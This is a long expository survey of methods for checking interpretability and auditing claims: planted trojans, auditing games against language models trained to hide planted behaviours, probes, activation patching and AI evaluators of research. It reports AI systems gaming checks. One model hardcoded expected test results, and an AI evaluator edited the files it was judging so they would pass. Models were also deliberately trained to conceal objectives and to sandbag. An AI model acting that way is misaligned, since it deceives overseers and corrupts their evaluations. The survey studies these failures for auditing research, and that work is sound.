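A trojan is a planted rule that makes a network give a particular wrong answer when the input contains a trigger. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve trojans in an image classifier by altering or relabeling a small fraction of its training images.

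| Trigger | Example | How often the trojans worked (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A small picture pasted into the image | A smiley face makes anything a "bullfrog" | 92–98 |
| A texture applied to the whole image | Jaguar fur makes anything a "vizsla", a breed of dog | 82–100 |
| An object already in the photograph | A fork makes anything a "cicada" | 31–43 |

Half of the trojans in the first two rows worked on only one class of image each. For example, a green star made the network classify images of wallets as "orangutan".

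Casper and colleagues knew where they had pasted each small picture, so they knew which pixels a saliency map should mark. They ran 16 saliency methods on two networks with these trojans and measured how well each map matched the trigger's location. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures how much the output changes, consistently beat an edge detector. Five other methods beat the edge detector modestly on average. The test was also lenient, because the methods received images that contained the trigger, which someone looking for an unknown fault may not have.

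Other methods don't need such images because they construct a picture from scratch that makes the network give a chosen answer. If the method works, a picture built to produce the answer "cicada" should look something like a fork. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two of their own on 1,000 people. Each person saw pictures for all twelve trojans and tried to pick each trigger from eight options.

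Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no single method got people above 50%. None of the methods worked for the textures. People who saw the pictures from all nine methods did best, but their lead was not statistically significant.

Finding a real fault would be harder, because nobody would supply eight candidate triggers or reveal that "cicada" was the label to investigate. Casper and colleagues add that real faults may also be harder to find because networks tend to learn planted trojans as unusually strong associations. They are also cautious about the failures, since a quiz about twelve trojans may not measure what a method is good for.

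### Auditing a model for a hidden behavior

In an auditing game, one group plants a behavior in a language model and other groups try to discover it. A model with a planted unwanted behavior is called a model organism. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game with a model they had trained to exploit its reward and hide this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that SAEs were one of several techniques in that game. In another game, conversation alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately performed below their ability.

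These games need skilled people, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent that can repeat the investigation many times. They also replaced the single model with 56, made by planting each of 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. The behaviors include flattering the user, quietly favoring Russia's interests, and praising the work of Anthropic's researchers but treating everyone else normally.

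To plant a behavior, the researchers trained the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown it. The resulting models often admitted the behavior when asked, so a second round of training taught them to conceal it. The weaker form of this training used only examples of successful concealment, while the stronger form also penalized confessions.

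The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. It made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5 |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0 |
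| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2 |
| Finishing an answer whose opening words are given, with the same help | 51.6 |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0 |
| Reports from an automated audit | 30.9 |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3 |

The agent found the favoritism toward Anthropic's researchers mainly by having the model write the user's messages. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool and the helper, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

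Tools that read or change activations were less useful. On models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on the corresponding models trained on conversations, and after the stronger concealment training the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. In one favorable case, SAEs helped the agent discover a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, up from 1, while three other tools raised the count to 14 or 15.

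A tool can score low even when it finds useful evidence, because the agent may not use it well. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE showed features for the format of programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about coding and puzzles. The agent also ignored the tool for continuing raw text in two thirds of the attempts where it was available, which partly explains why the helper made such a difference. Steering toward honesty made the investigations worse, because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have and the agent investigated those instead. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may make better use of the same evidence.

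The winning tool's score depends heavily on how the behaviors were trained into the models. Having the model continue raw text succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behavior is likely to generate more of them, but a real model may never have been trained on a description of its faults. The tool helped much less on models trained on conversations. When those models also had the stronger concealment training, no tool outperformed chat by more than 2.1 points.

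### Traces left by the training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that the usual ways of making model organisms leave marks that have little to do with the behavior itself. Finetuning means training an existing model further, and here the training data were narrow, with every example related to the same subject. The team ran each model before and after finetuning on 10,000 ordinary web texts and calculated the average change in activations at each of the first five tokens:

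δ = average of (activations after finetuning − activations before)

δ carried information about the planted behavior even though the texts were unrelated to it. When the team added δ to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about baking cakes. The pattern appeared across 33 model organisms with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent that had this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the finetuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as good at identifying details.

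Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. When every training example is about baking, the model can learn to predict baking in any context. Removing the difference in activations made the models worse on their finetuning data and better on unrelated text, which fits this explanation. Mixing unrelated text into the finetuning data removed most of the trace, though it sometimes kept the model from learning the behavior properly.

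A method can score well on model organisms by detecting recent training on a single subject. Unwanted behaviors that arise during ordinary training, which covers many subjects at once, might leave no such trace.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to military topics. They used seven training methods and two base models of about a billion parameters, and adjusted the training so that different versions of a quirk showed up about equally often. Sheshadri and colleagues had not done this, so some of their models may have been harder to audit simply because they showed the behavior less often.

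The matched models still differed greatly in how easy they were to read. One of the methods was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in models trained directly to have it. The rate fell to 16.3% in copies made by distillation, in which a model from a different family trains on answers written by a model with the quirk, possibly because the copies learned from ordinary-looking answers and never saw the artificial material used to plant the quirk.

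Szablewski and colleagues made their most realistic models by working the quirk into the data for one stage of original training, in which a model learns to prefer some answers to others. These models were often among the hardest to interpret, which suggests that the methods would do worse on behaviors that develop naturally than they do on ordinary model organisms.

Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the quirks harder to find, contrary to what Minder and colleagues had reported. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, mixing lowered the success rate substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. The ranking of training methods by how easy their quirks were to find also changed with the quirk and the base model. Random variation in training probably doesn't explain these differences, since shuffling the order of the data had little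 effect, but the team had the resources to run this test for only one quirk.

Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each interpretability method on models made in many different ways, and matching and reporting the strength of the behavior. Their models are too small to show whether the same differences would appear for deception in a large model. Most of their successes also relied on comparing a model with an earlier version of itself, and an auditor of a real model may have no suitable version to compare it with.

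### Answers that nature supplies

In genomics, researchers can sometimes check an explanation against a known answer without planting one. For example, some networks predict whether a particular protein will bind to a stretch of DNA, and laboratory experiments have located many of the exact binding sites. In the position paper *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) used these sites to test five explanation methods on three networks.

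One check took the stretch of DNA that each method marked most strongly and measured how much of it overlapped the known binding site. For CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive binding site, the median overlap on one network was above 0.5 for every method. For two other proteins, SP1 and TBP, it was close to zero. The methods also disagreed, with an average rank correlation below 0.4 for every pair.

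A few well-chosen examples would hide all this, since even a poor method sometimes marks the right place. Zhou, Huang and Li used a language model to extract information from 3,575 genomics papers that used such methods. In the extracted data, 86% of the papers used only one method, and most reported only one to three successes.

However, the laboratory result shows where the protein binds, which may not be what the network uses to predict binding. SP1 binds in regions rich in the DNA letters G and C, so a network could predict binding from the overall share of these letters. A correct explanation of that network would miss the binding site. Zhou, Huang and Li therefore also masked the positions that each method ranked highest. For SP1 and TBP, one network's predictions changed little, so the methods had apparently also missed what that network relied on. This evidence is weaker than a planted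 mechanism would provide, because the predictions of a network that uses the overall share of letters might also change little when a few letters are masked.

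## Tests devised for one particular claim

The checks described so far apply to a whole kind of claim, such as any saliency map or any defense. In four cases between 2021 and 2023, researchers found an error by using a test they derived from the claim itself.

### A neuron with a different meaning in each dataset

Researchers often name a neuron after reading the texts that activate it most, as they do with SAE features. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to neurons in BERT's final layer. Many neurons seemed to have clear meanings on one dataset, but many of those meanings disappeared when the team tried to confirm them on a second.

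The main example is neuron 221. Among Quora questions, it responded most to those about what a song means. Among Wikipedia sentences, it responded most to historical events introduced by a date, and among sentences from novels, to people taking an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase.

The team then used four text collections with about 625,000 sentences in all. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction in the activations, or a random sample. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random samples. A neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the collections.

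Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT represents sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region of activation space, so a different cluster lies furthest along the direction in each. Some of the patterns may have been imaginary, since one annotator reported an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

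BERT may still have directions with a consistent meaning. The team sorted sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. This happened in all four collections for 1.9% of neuron-word pairs. Chance would produce it about 1.7% of the time in one collection, and almost never in four independent ones. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) reports the study's conclusion as being that none of the dataset concepts reflects what a neuron encodes, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

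A similar mistake can happen within one dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes an SAE feature that seemed important for completing sentences such as "Ben gave it to". The average effect supported this, but the feature was involved in only one of the two possible orders of the names. The paper recommends reporting both the average effect and how much the effect varies.

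### Finding what a model believes without labels

A probe for truth normally needs statements that people have labeled true or false, which is a problem for questions people can't answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. They argued that truth is consistent in a way that few other features in a language model are likely to be, because a statement and its negation can't both be true.

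CCS turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activations on both and subtracts the average for each ending, so that a probe can't simply read off the last word. The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and training minimizes

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second term penalizes indecision. Answers of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01.

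In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that this loss isn't specific to truth. A probe could instead track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. It would output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if the question has the property, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 if it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value.

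A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Replacing 0.9 and 0.1 with 0.1 and 0.9 reverses the probe's answer to a question without changing the loss. By reversing the right answers, someone can turn any probe into one that tracks any property they like. (For probabilities that don't add up to 1, this requires a small correction to the loss, which the team made.)

The theorems show that such probes exist, but training might never find them, and a simple probe might be unable to represent them. So Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to the text to see what the probes learned. They asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS had classified the reviews well without the extra word, but with it, accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing. Many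 of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting points, identified the extra word every time. Two other methods that learn without labels also followed the extra word. A probe trained with labels still worked well, so the activations still contained the sentiment.

Real data rarely contains anything that artificial, so the next prompts included an opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again chosen at random. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The team notes that the probes may only have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the last word of the prompt. The prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, so the probes might have picked up what the model predicted would come next.

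In a subtler version, the task was to identify the topic of a text. The examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except about companies, because she dislikes capitalism, but the prompt never gave her opinion on the text being classified. Almost half of the CCS probes still gave her wrong answer for companies, while the other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate.

Burns had suggested that a model would have only a few features as consistent as truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of many people and groups would help a model predict internet text. A new method could test for more kinds of consistency, but a simulated person's beliefs may pass those tests too.

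CCS did work on the ordinary prompts, so the experiments don't show that it always fails. But the consistency loss may have contributed little to that success. Principal component analysis (PCA), which doesn't optimize for consistency, made similar predictions. An earlier analysis of the original results had found PCA about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

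ROME is a method for changing a single fact in a language model by editing the weights of one layer. Its inventors chose the layer using causal tracing, which works as follows:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and record the probability of "Seattle". In one example it was 92.3%.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.1%.
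3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original activations in a few neighboring layers. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those layers carry.

On average, the effect was largest in the early-to-middle layers, and edits there worked well. The edits seemed to work because the facts were stored in those layers.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues saw in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that, if this conclusion is right, edits to each fact should work best in the layers where causal tracing finds that fact. Tracing places some facts in much earlier or later layers than others, but the original comparison had averaged over facts, so it could not test this prediction.

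"Does Localization Inform Editing?" tested 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. In layer 6, where ROME normally edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

These figures alone are less decisive than they look, because the average edit scored above 96% of the maximum in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The 94.7% probably reflects mostly the difference between the last layer and the rest. But the result also held for other editing methods and for other tasks, such as erasing a fact or reinforcing it. In these cases the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain,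 but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most in an artificial task that used the same noisy prompts as tracing.

Many studies had validated their claims by inferring a fact's location from a successful edit. Hase and colleagues' result undermines that inference, but they don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. It may correctly show where the model carries a fact, even if an edit in another layer can override that information.

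*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tested the same inference for truthfulness by editing attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Experiments that edited 16 heads at once had already given little support for localization, but one could object that changing so many heads can produce almost any behavior. The researchers therefore picked 24 heads at random and searched for the best possible edit to each one alone. Five of these single-head edits worked just as well, and probes could not read truthfulness accurately from any of those five heads.

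### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

Swapping activations between two inputs seems to give better evidence of location than editing does, because the new activations come from the model itself. Researchers often swap only the part along one direction v. If the activations are t in the run they are changing and s in the run they copy from, the patched activations are

t + ((s − t) · v) v,

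where v has length 1. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains v so that the patch changes the model's answer as intended. If it succeeds on new examples, researchers usually conclude that v holds the information they were looking for.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how patching along a direction v can go wrong. For the patch to work, the two runs must differ along v, and changes along v must affect the output. Nanda realized that v can get each of these properties from a different, unrelated direction.

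Suppose a layer has only two activations, and later layers use only the second. The first is 1 if a sentence mentions Anna before Ben and −1 if it mentions Ben first. The second is 0 for every real sentence. This layer therefore contributes nothing to the model's answer, and information about the name order bypasses it to reach later layers. A researcher patches from a sentence with activations (1, 0) into one with (−1, 0).

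| Part copied | Activations after the patch | Value that later layers read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second activation | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal direction, (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | 1 |

The two runs differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding that to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). Later layers read the second number, which is now 1, a value it never takes with real text. If a 1 pushes the model toward the other name, the patch succeeds, even though copying the whole layer would have done nothing. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant.

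They found this in GPT-2 Small on the names task, using DAS to search layer 8's MLP, a block that processes each token separately. The block has 3,072 activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect the output. For comparison, they also ran DAS on the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output. Information at a given token can bypass an MLP but not the residual stream.

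The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Part copied | MLP (%) | Residual stream (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| All activations | −8 | 123.6 |

Most of the effect in the MLP depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. The team also found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect does not require the MLP to have learned anything.

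This may also explain Hase and colleagues' result. In a wide range of layers in GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated almost all of the effect. An edit can therefore create a new pathway to the answer in a layer that never stored the fact.

### The reply from the inventors of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They repeated the names experiment and got similar numbers, but interpret them differently.

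The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that the log-odds measure can exaggerate an effect. If an intervention lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the log-odds fall by about 50%, but the answer stays the same. On this task, however, the model normally favors the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% drop in the log-odds would reduce that to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues consider this substantial for one component, since several components usually contribute to an answer.

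Wu and colleagues also criticize the experiments on facts for training and testing a direction on the same pair of facts. Such a direction may not work for any other facts. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the names experiment, where the test sentences had new names and new wording.

Wu and colleagues' main technical argument is against removing the disconnected part. They use a toy network from the original paper, in which an input x produces three activations, (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second plus the third. The third activation carries the signal, and copying it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. When they removed the disconnected part of the third activation's direction and patched along the rest, the output was only 1.8. They conclude that the test rejects even a correct explanation.

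The 1.8 depends on a choice of scale. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues patched along the shortened version, (0, 0.4, 0.2). The original code first restores it to length 1. The patched activations are then (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the correct direction passes. (A footnote in the reply says that restoring the length would increase the loss, but in this calculation the loss disappears.) The bad direction also passes, because the toy network has only one output and removing the disconnected part of any direction that affects it leaves the same line. The toy network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works.

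The remaining disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's coordinates can swap the dormant and disconnected directions with the one that carries the signal. They call the MLP direction an illusion because they treat the MLP as a meaningful unit, and as a whole it does almost nothing on this task. Another interpretation is that the MLP contains two signals that cancel out and the patch separates them, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to be true of every MLP where such directions exist. Wu and colleagues see the directions as facts about the geometry of the activations, which a good method should discover. Both teams agree that name order is easy to find in the residual stream after layer 8 and that the MLP there plays little part in it.

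### What prompted each test

Bolukbasi and colleagues were trying to confirm their findings on a second dataset when the results contradicted them. Farquhar and colleagues started from the loss function, and their proof led them to the experiment with random words. Hase and colleagues tested an implication that earlier work had checked only on average. The team that proposed the dormant pathway started with a geometric idea, then looked for the pathway in a real model.

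Established checks could have revealed problems in some of these cases. Random directions in BERT seemed as meaningful as neurons, and DAS succeeded on an MLP with random weights, so comparisons with a random version would have cast doubt on both claims. A simple baseline would have shown that the consistency loss added little to CCS, though not that the probes would follow Alice's opinion. None of the six established checks would have tested whether the location of a fact predicts where to edit it. ROME did change facts, so a test of its usefulness would have made the mistaken explanation look better.

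Méloux and colleagues warn that many explanations can fit the same data. This is literally true of CCS, where every yes-or-no property fits the loss equally well. But a researcher can't tell from the warning which rival explanation to test, and each of the four teams had to find a specific one.

### Turning the tests into procedures

The lesson from BERT is the easiest to reuse, since anyone can repeat an analysis on several datasets. The comparison by Hase and colleagues also applies to other methods that score each layer. They reran it with a second way of locating facts, a second dataset and a second model.

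Farquhar and colleagues offered their distractions as sanity checks for future methods. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into public datasets in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. In one, a method has to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a math problem, and one of the two, picked at random, has extra punctuation, a different tense or the approval of a character in the prompt. They also added two new challenges: training data in which nearly all the examples have the same label, and questions with no factual answer. They tested prompting methods, unsupervised probes and a probe trained on easier, labeled questions, and none did reliably well on any of the three challenges. Passing the distraction tests would show that a future method ignores these particular distractions, but researchers would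 still have to think of others to test.

Removing the disconnected part of a direction is routine for an MLP, because the weights determine which changes can't affect the output. The residual stream has no such part, so Makelov and colleagues ran the test there by using earlier work identifying the attention heads that pick the name, and removing the part of the direction that those heads don't read.

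Later work looked for a more general test. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) found that interventions commonly produce activations unlike any that occur naturally. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate "hidden pathways" that the model never normally uses. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Liu and Chen planted such pathways in four language models to see which methods could detect them. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed which successful patches had depended on them.

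Distance from the nearest natural activations was a poor warning sign. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", it scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying patches that succeeded through a planted pathway, where guessing scores 0.5. Liu and Chen instead forced the neurons in later layers back into their normal ranges and measured how much of the model's decision disappeared. This measure scored 0.82 or higher when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A refined version did better in some of these cases, but none of the measures was reliable.

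In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one task when DAS was not allowed to use the genuine direction. These figures exclude any pathway that keeps each neuron within its normal range.

*reward-lens* (2026) automates a version of this check in a library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library measures how far patched activations lie from the average of normal ones, adjusting for how the normal ones vary, and flags any distance above 2. It labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if the patch's effect is at least a tenth of the effect it is compared with. This rule doesn't test whether the model normally uses the pathway, and Liu and Chen found that the same kind of distance gave inconsistent results across models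 and tasks. The cutoff may also be far too low. Under the library's formula, the average squared distance of normal activations equals the number of activations in the component, so in a component with 64 activations, the normal distance is typically about 8. Unless the software rescales the distance, it would flag almost every normal activation.

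## Which steps of each check a machine can carry out

How much of a check a machine can do depends on the step. A program can apply a cutoff to thousands of results, as the library for reward models does, but a wrong cutoff will make thousands of the verdicts wrong.

Every check has five steps: choosing a comparison for the result, building it, running it, setting a threshold, and interpreting the outcome. When Méloux and colleagues tested BERT for sentiment, for example, they chose random networks rather than guessing as the comparison and set the threshold at 5% significance. The outcome was hard to interpret because they had built only 20 random copies.

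In the table, a step is mechanical if an ordinary program can do it by following a written procedure. It needs judgment if the procedure leaves something for a person or an AI system to decide.

| Check | Choose the comparison | Build it | Run it | Set the threshold | Interpret the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random networks | Mostly mechanical: the same network with random weights | Mechanical | Mechanical | Mechanical: a p-value from the random copies | Judgment: the inputs may explain a match |
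| Control tasks | Judgment: the labels must fit the suspected shortcut | Mechanical | Mechanical | Judgment: selectivity has no standard cutoff | Judgment: the network may not use what the probe reads |
| Simple baselines | Judgment: which rival method, with what information | Mostly mechanical: equal data and tuning | Mechanical | Mechanical: a significance test | Judgment: a method that loses may still have found something real |
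| Downstream tasks | Judgment: which task people need done | Judgment: data that don't give the answer away | Mechanical, unless people take part | Judgment: how much improvement is worth the cost | Judgment: the task may be at fault |
| Adaptive attacks | Mechanical: the defense's own claim | Judgment: a new attack for each defense | Mechanical | Mechanical: the stated threat model | Mechanical if the attack succeeds, judgment if it fails |
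| Planted ground truth | Judgment: something realistic to plant | Mostly mechanical: known training methods | Mechanical | Mechanical: better than guessing | Judgment: real cases may differ |

The check that compares results against random networks is the closest to fully automatic, because the comparison is nearly the same for every method. A person still has to make a few choices, and these can reverse the result, as the dispute over the signs in integrated gradients showed.

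A program can easily shuffle labels for a control task, but random labels would not have revealed that probes for harmful requests relied on phrasing. Someone had to suspect phrasing before they could test for it. Baselines depend even more on which comparison someone chooses. A program can train a word-counting classifier in seconds, but only after someone thinks of using one.

The result of an adaptive attack can be compared directly with the claim made for the defense, and the hard part is designing the attack. When a test uses planted answers, a program can count how many of them a method finds, but it can't decide whether the planted answers resemble anything in a real model.

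### Claims precise enough for a program

*From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) presents ARATest, a program that checks claims against reported results. Someone must first declare, for each claim, which quantities to compare, which cases the claim covers and what numerical rule to apply. ARATest then labels the claim "holds", "violated" or "inconclusive".

A program that checks a claim against a paper's table must compare only the rows the claim covers. One claim was that a measure predicts an image classifier's accuracy on four unfamiliar datasets better than the classifier's ordinary accuracy does. The paper's table shows the opposite for a fifth dataset, which the claim explicitly excludes. A program that compared every row would wrongly reject the claim.

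He and colleagues planted 553 faults in reported tables. ARATest found them all and raised no false alarm on 19 sound controls. A language model given the same evidence found 342, and one that also had a calculator found 319. Where no faults had been planted, ARATest found eight claims that contradicted the evidence it had been given. Two were errors in published papers, which the papers' authors confirmed. Four came from mistakes in converting the papers into the format ARATest reads.

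Only 54 of the 243 claims in the collection received a declaration that matched the claim and connected fully to its evidence. Most of the others need a different kind of verification. ARATest also tests only the comparison that the claim makes. If a paper says that a probe beats guessing, the software can confirm that it does, but not that a random network would have been the better comparison.

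### MechEvalAgent

*The Story is Not the Science* tested an AI agent on a larger share of the work. Its evaluator, MechEvalAgent, runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and examined 30 studies of how neural networks work. Human researchers produced ten of the studies. An AI agent produced the other 20, of which ten replicated published findings and ten explored open questions such as how a model recognizes sarcasm.

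The evaluator filled in a checklist on which every item was a pass or a fail. The items covered three areas:

- Coherence: for example, whether the conclusions match the recorded results, and whether the main results come with error bars or a significance test.
- Reproducibility: whether the code runs, and whether a fresh session of the agent, given the plan and code but not the report, gets results within 5% of the original ones.
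- Generalizability: whether the finding holds in at least one example on a new model and one on new data.

The team ran the evaluator three times on each study and counted an item as failed if any run failed it. Human experts took an average of 2.2 hours per study to complete the same checklist. The evaluator usually took less than half an hour for a study by an AI agent and about an hour for one by humans.

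MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of judgments. It caught 67 of the 87 failures they found and reported 51 others. One AI-written study said its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although the proposed circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In another study, removing the proposed circuit did 73% as much damage as removing random parts of the network.

In that last case, the study already included the right comparison, and the evaluator only had to detect that the conclusion didn't reflect it. The checklist doesn't cover whether a study should have included a random network or a simple baseline. So the evaluator builds and runs replications, applies thresholds that people set, and does some of the interpretation, but it leaves most of the choice of comparison to the original researchers.

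A program that passed every item would have agreed with the experts about 85% of the time, because they found only 87 failures in roughly 600 judgments (about 20 items for each of 30 studies). Catching 67 of the 87 failures is therefore better evidence than the 80% agreement, since a program that passed every item would have caught none.

Some of the 51 extra issues may be differences of interpretation. The evaluator and the experts agreed on whether the code was redundant in only 30% to 40% of studies, mostly because the evaluator objected to repeated blocks that the experts accepted. These objections could account for up to about 20 of the 51 issues. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and each study had only one expert reviewer. They rated the evaluator's reasoning above 4.7 out of 5, but nobody independent of the project rated it.

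The evaluator tended to interpret ambiguities in the checklist in a study's favor, and in early runs it sometimes edited the files it was supposed to judge so that they would pass. The team restricted its access to the files and tightened its instructions. The evaluator also missed 20 failures that the experts caught, including a study that reported a neuron's effect on one translation task as if it were the average over all the tasks.

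The evaluator's agreement with the experts fell to about 45% when it could not run the code, whether it could read the code or only the report. It gave failing marks to far too many items, especially on replication and generalizability, which are hard to judge by reading.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) found a similar effect with an AI auditor that looked for four faults in AI-written research, such as reporting only the best of several test results. Given only the paper, the auditor flagged 47% of the faulty projects and 44% of the sound ones, barely better than guessing. Given the code and the logs of every experiment as well, it flagged 78% of the faulty projects and 30% of the sound ones.

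Even with the better figures, most of the auditor's flags would be false alarms if faults were uncommon. If 100 of 1,000 projects had the fault, the auditor would flag 78 of those and 270 of the sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be right. The necessary records are also often missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found that code is public for 83% of the systems, but the random seeds and logs needed to repeat a run exactly are public for only 38%.

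### Recognizing a bad comparison

Choosing a comparison requires telling a sound experiment from a flawed one. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with 1,858 pairs of experiment designs. One design in each pair came from a published machine learning paper, and the other was a copy with one flaw added, typically by changing about 2% of the text. The flaws included tuning one method more than the competing method and using a measurement that no longer matched the claim.

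Each model had to pick the sounder of two designs and got credit only if it chose correctly with the designs shown in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, close to the best result, while the earlier Opus 4.6 scored 43%. When models chose wrongly, they sometimes praised the flawed design for being more specific or more conventional, even when the detail they praised was the flaw.

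These scores probably understate how often the models recognize a flaw. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that several models found easy, and human reviewers judged only about 86% of the pairs valid, so even a perfect judge might not score 100%. But the test was easier than real reviewing in one way, because the model saw the sound design next to the flawed one, while a reviewer normally sees one design and has to think of the better one.

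Earlier AI research systems chose datasets badly. Luo and colleagues asked two of them to pick four of 20 datasets for testing a new method. One system took the first four on the list in 82% of its runs, however the list was ordered. The other chose from the easiest group 47% of the time when it could see the best previous scores, compared with 18% when it could not. Someone who reruns such a study exactly will use the same poorly chosen datasets and get the same results.

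### AI reviewers that look for errors

Several teams have measured how well AI systems find errors in scientific papers by planting errors in them.

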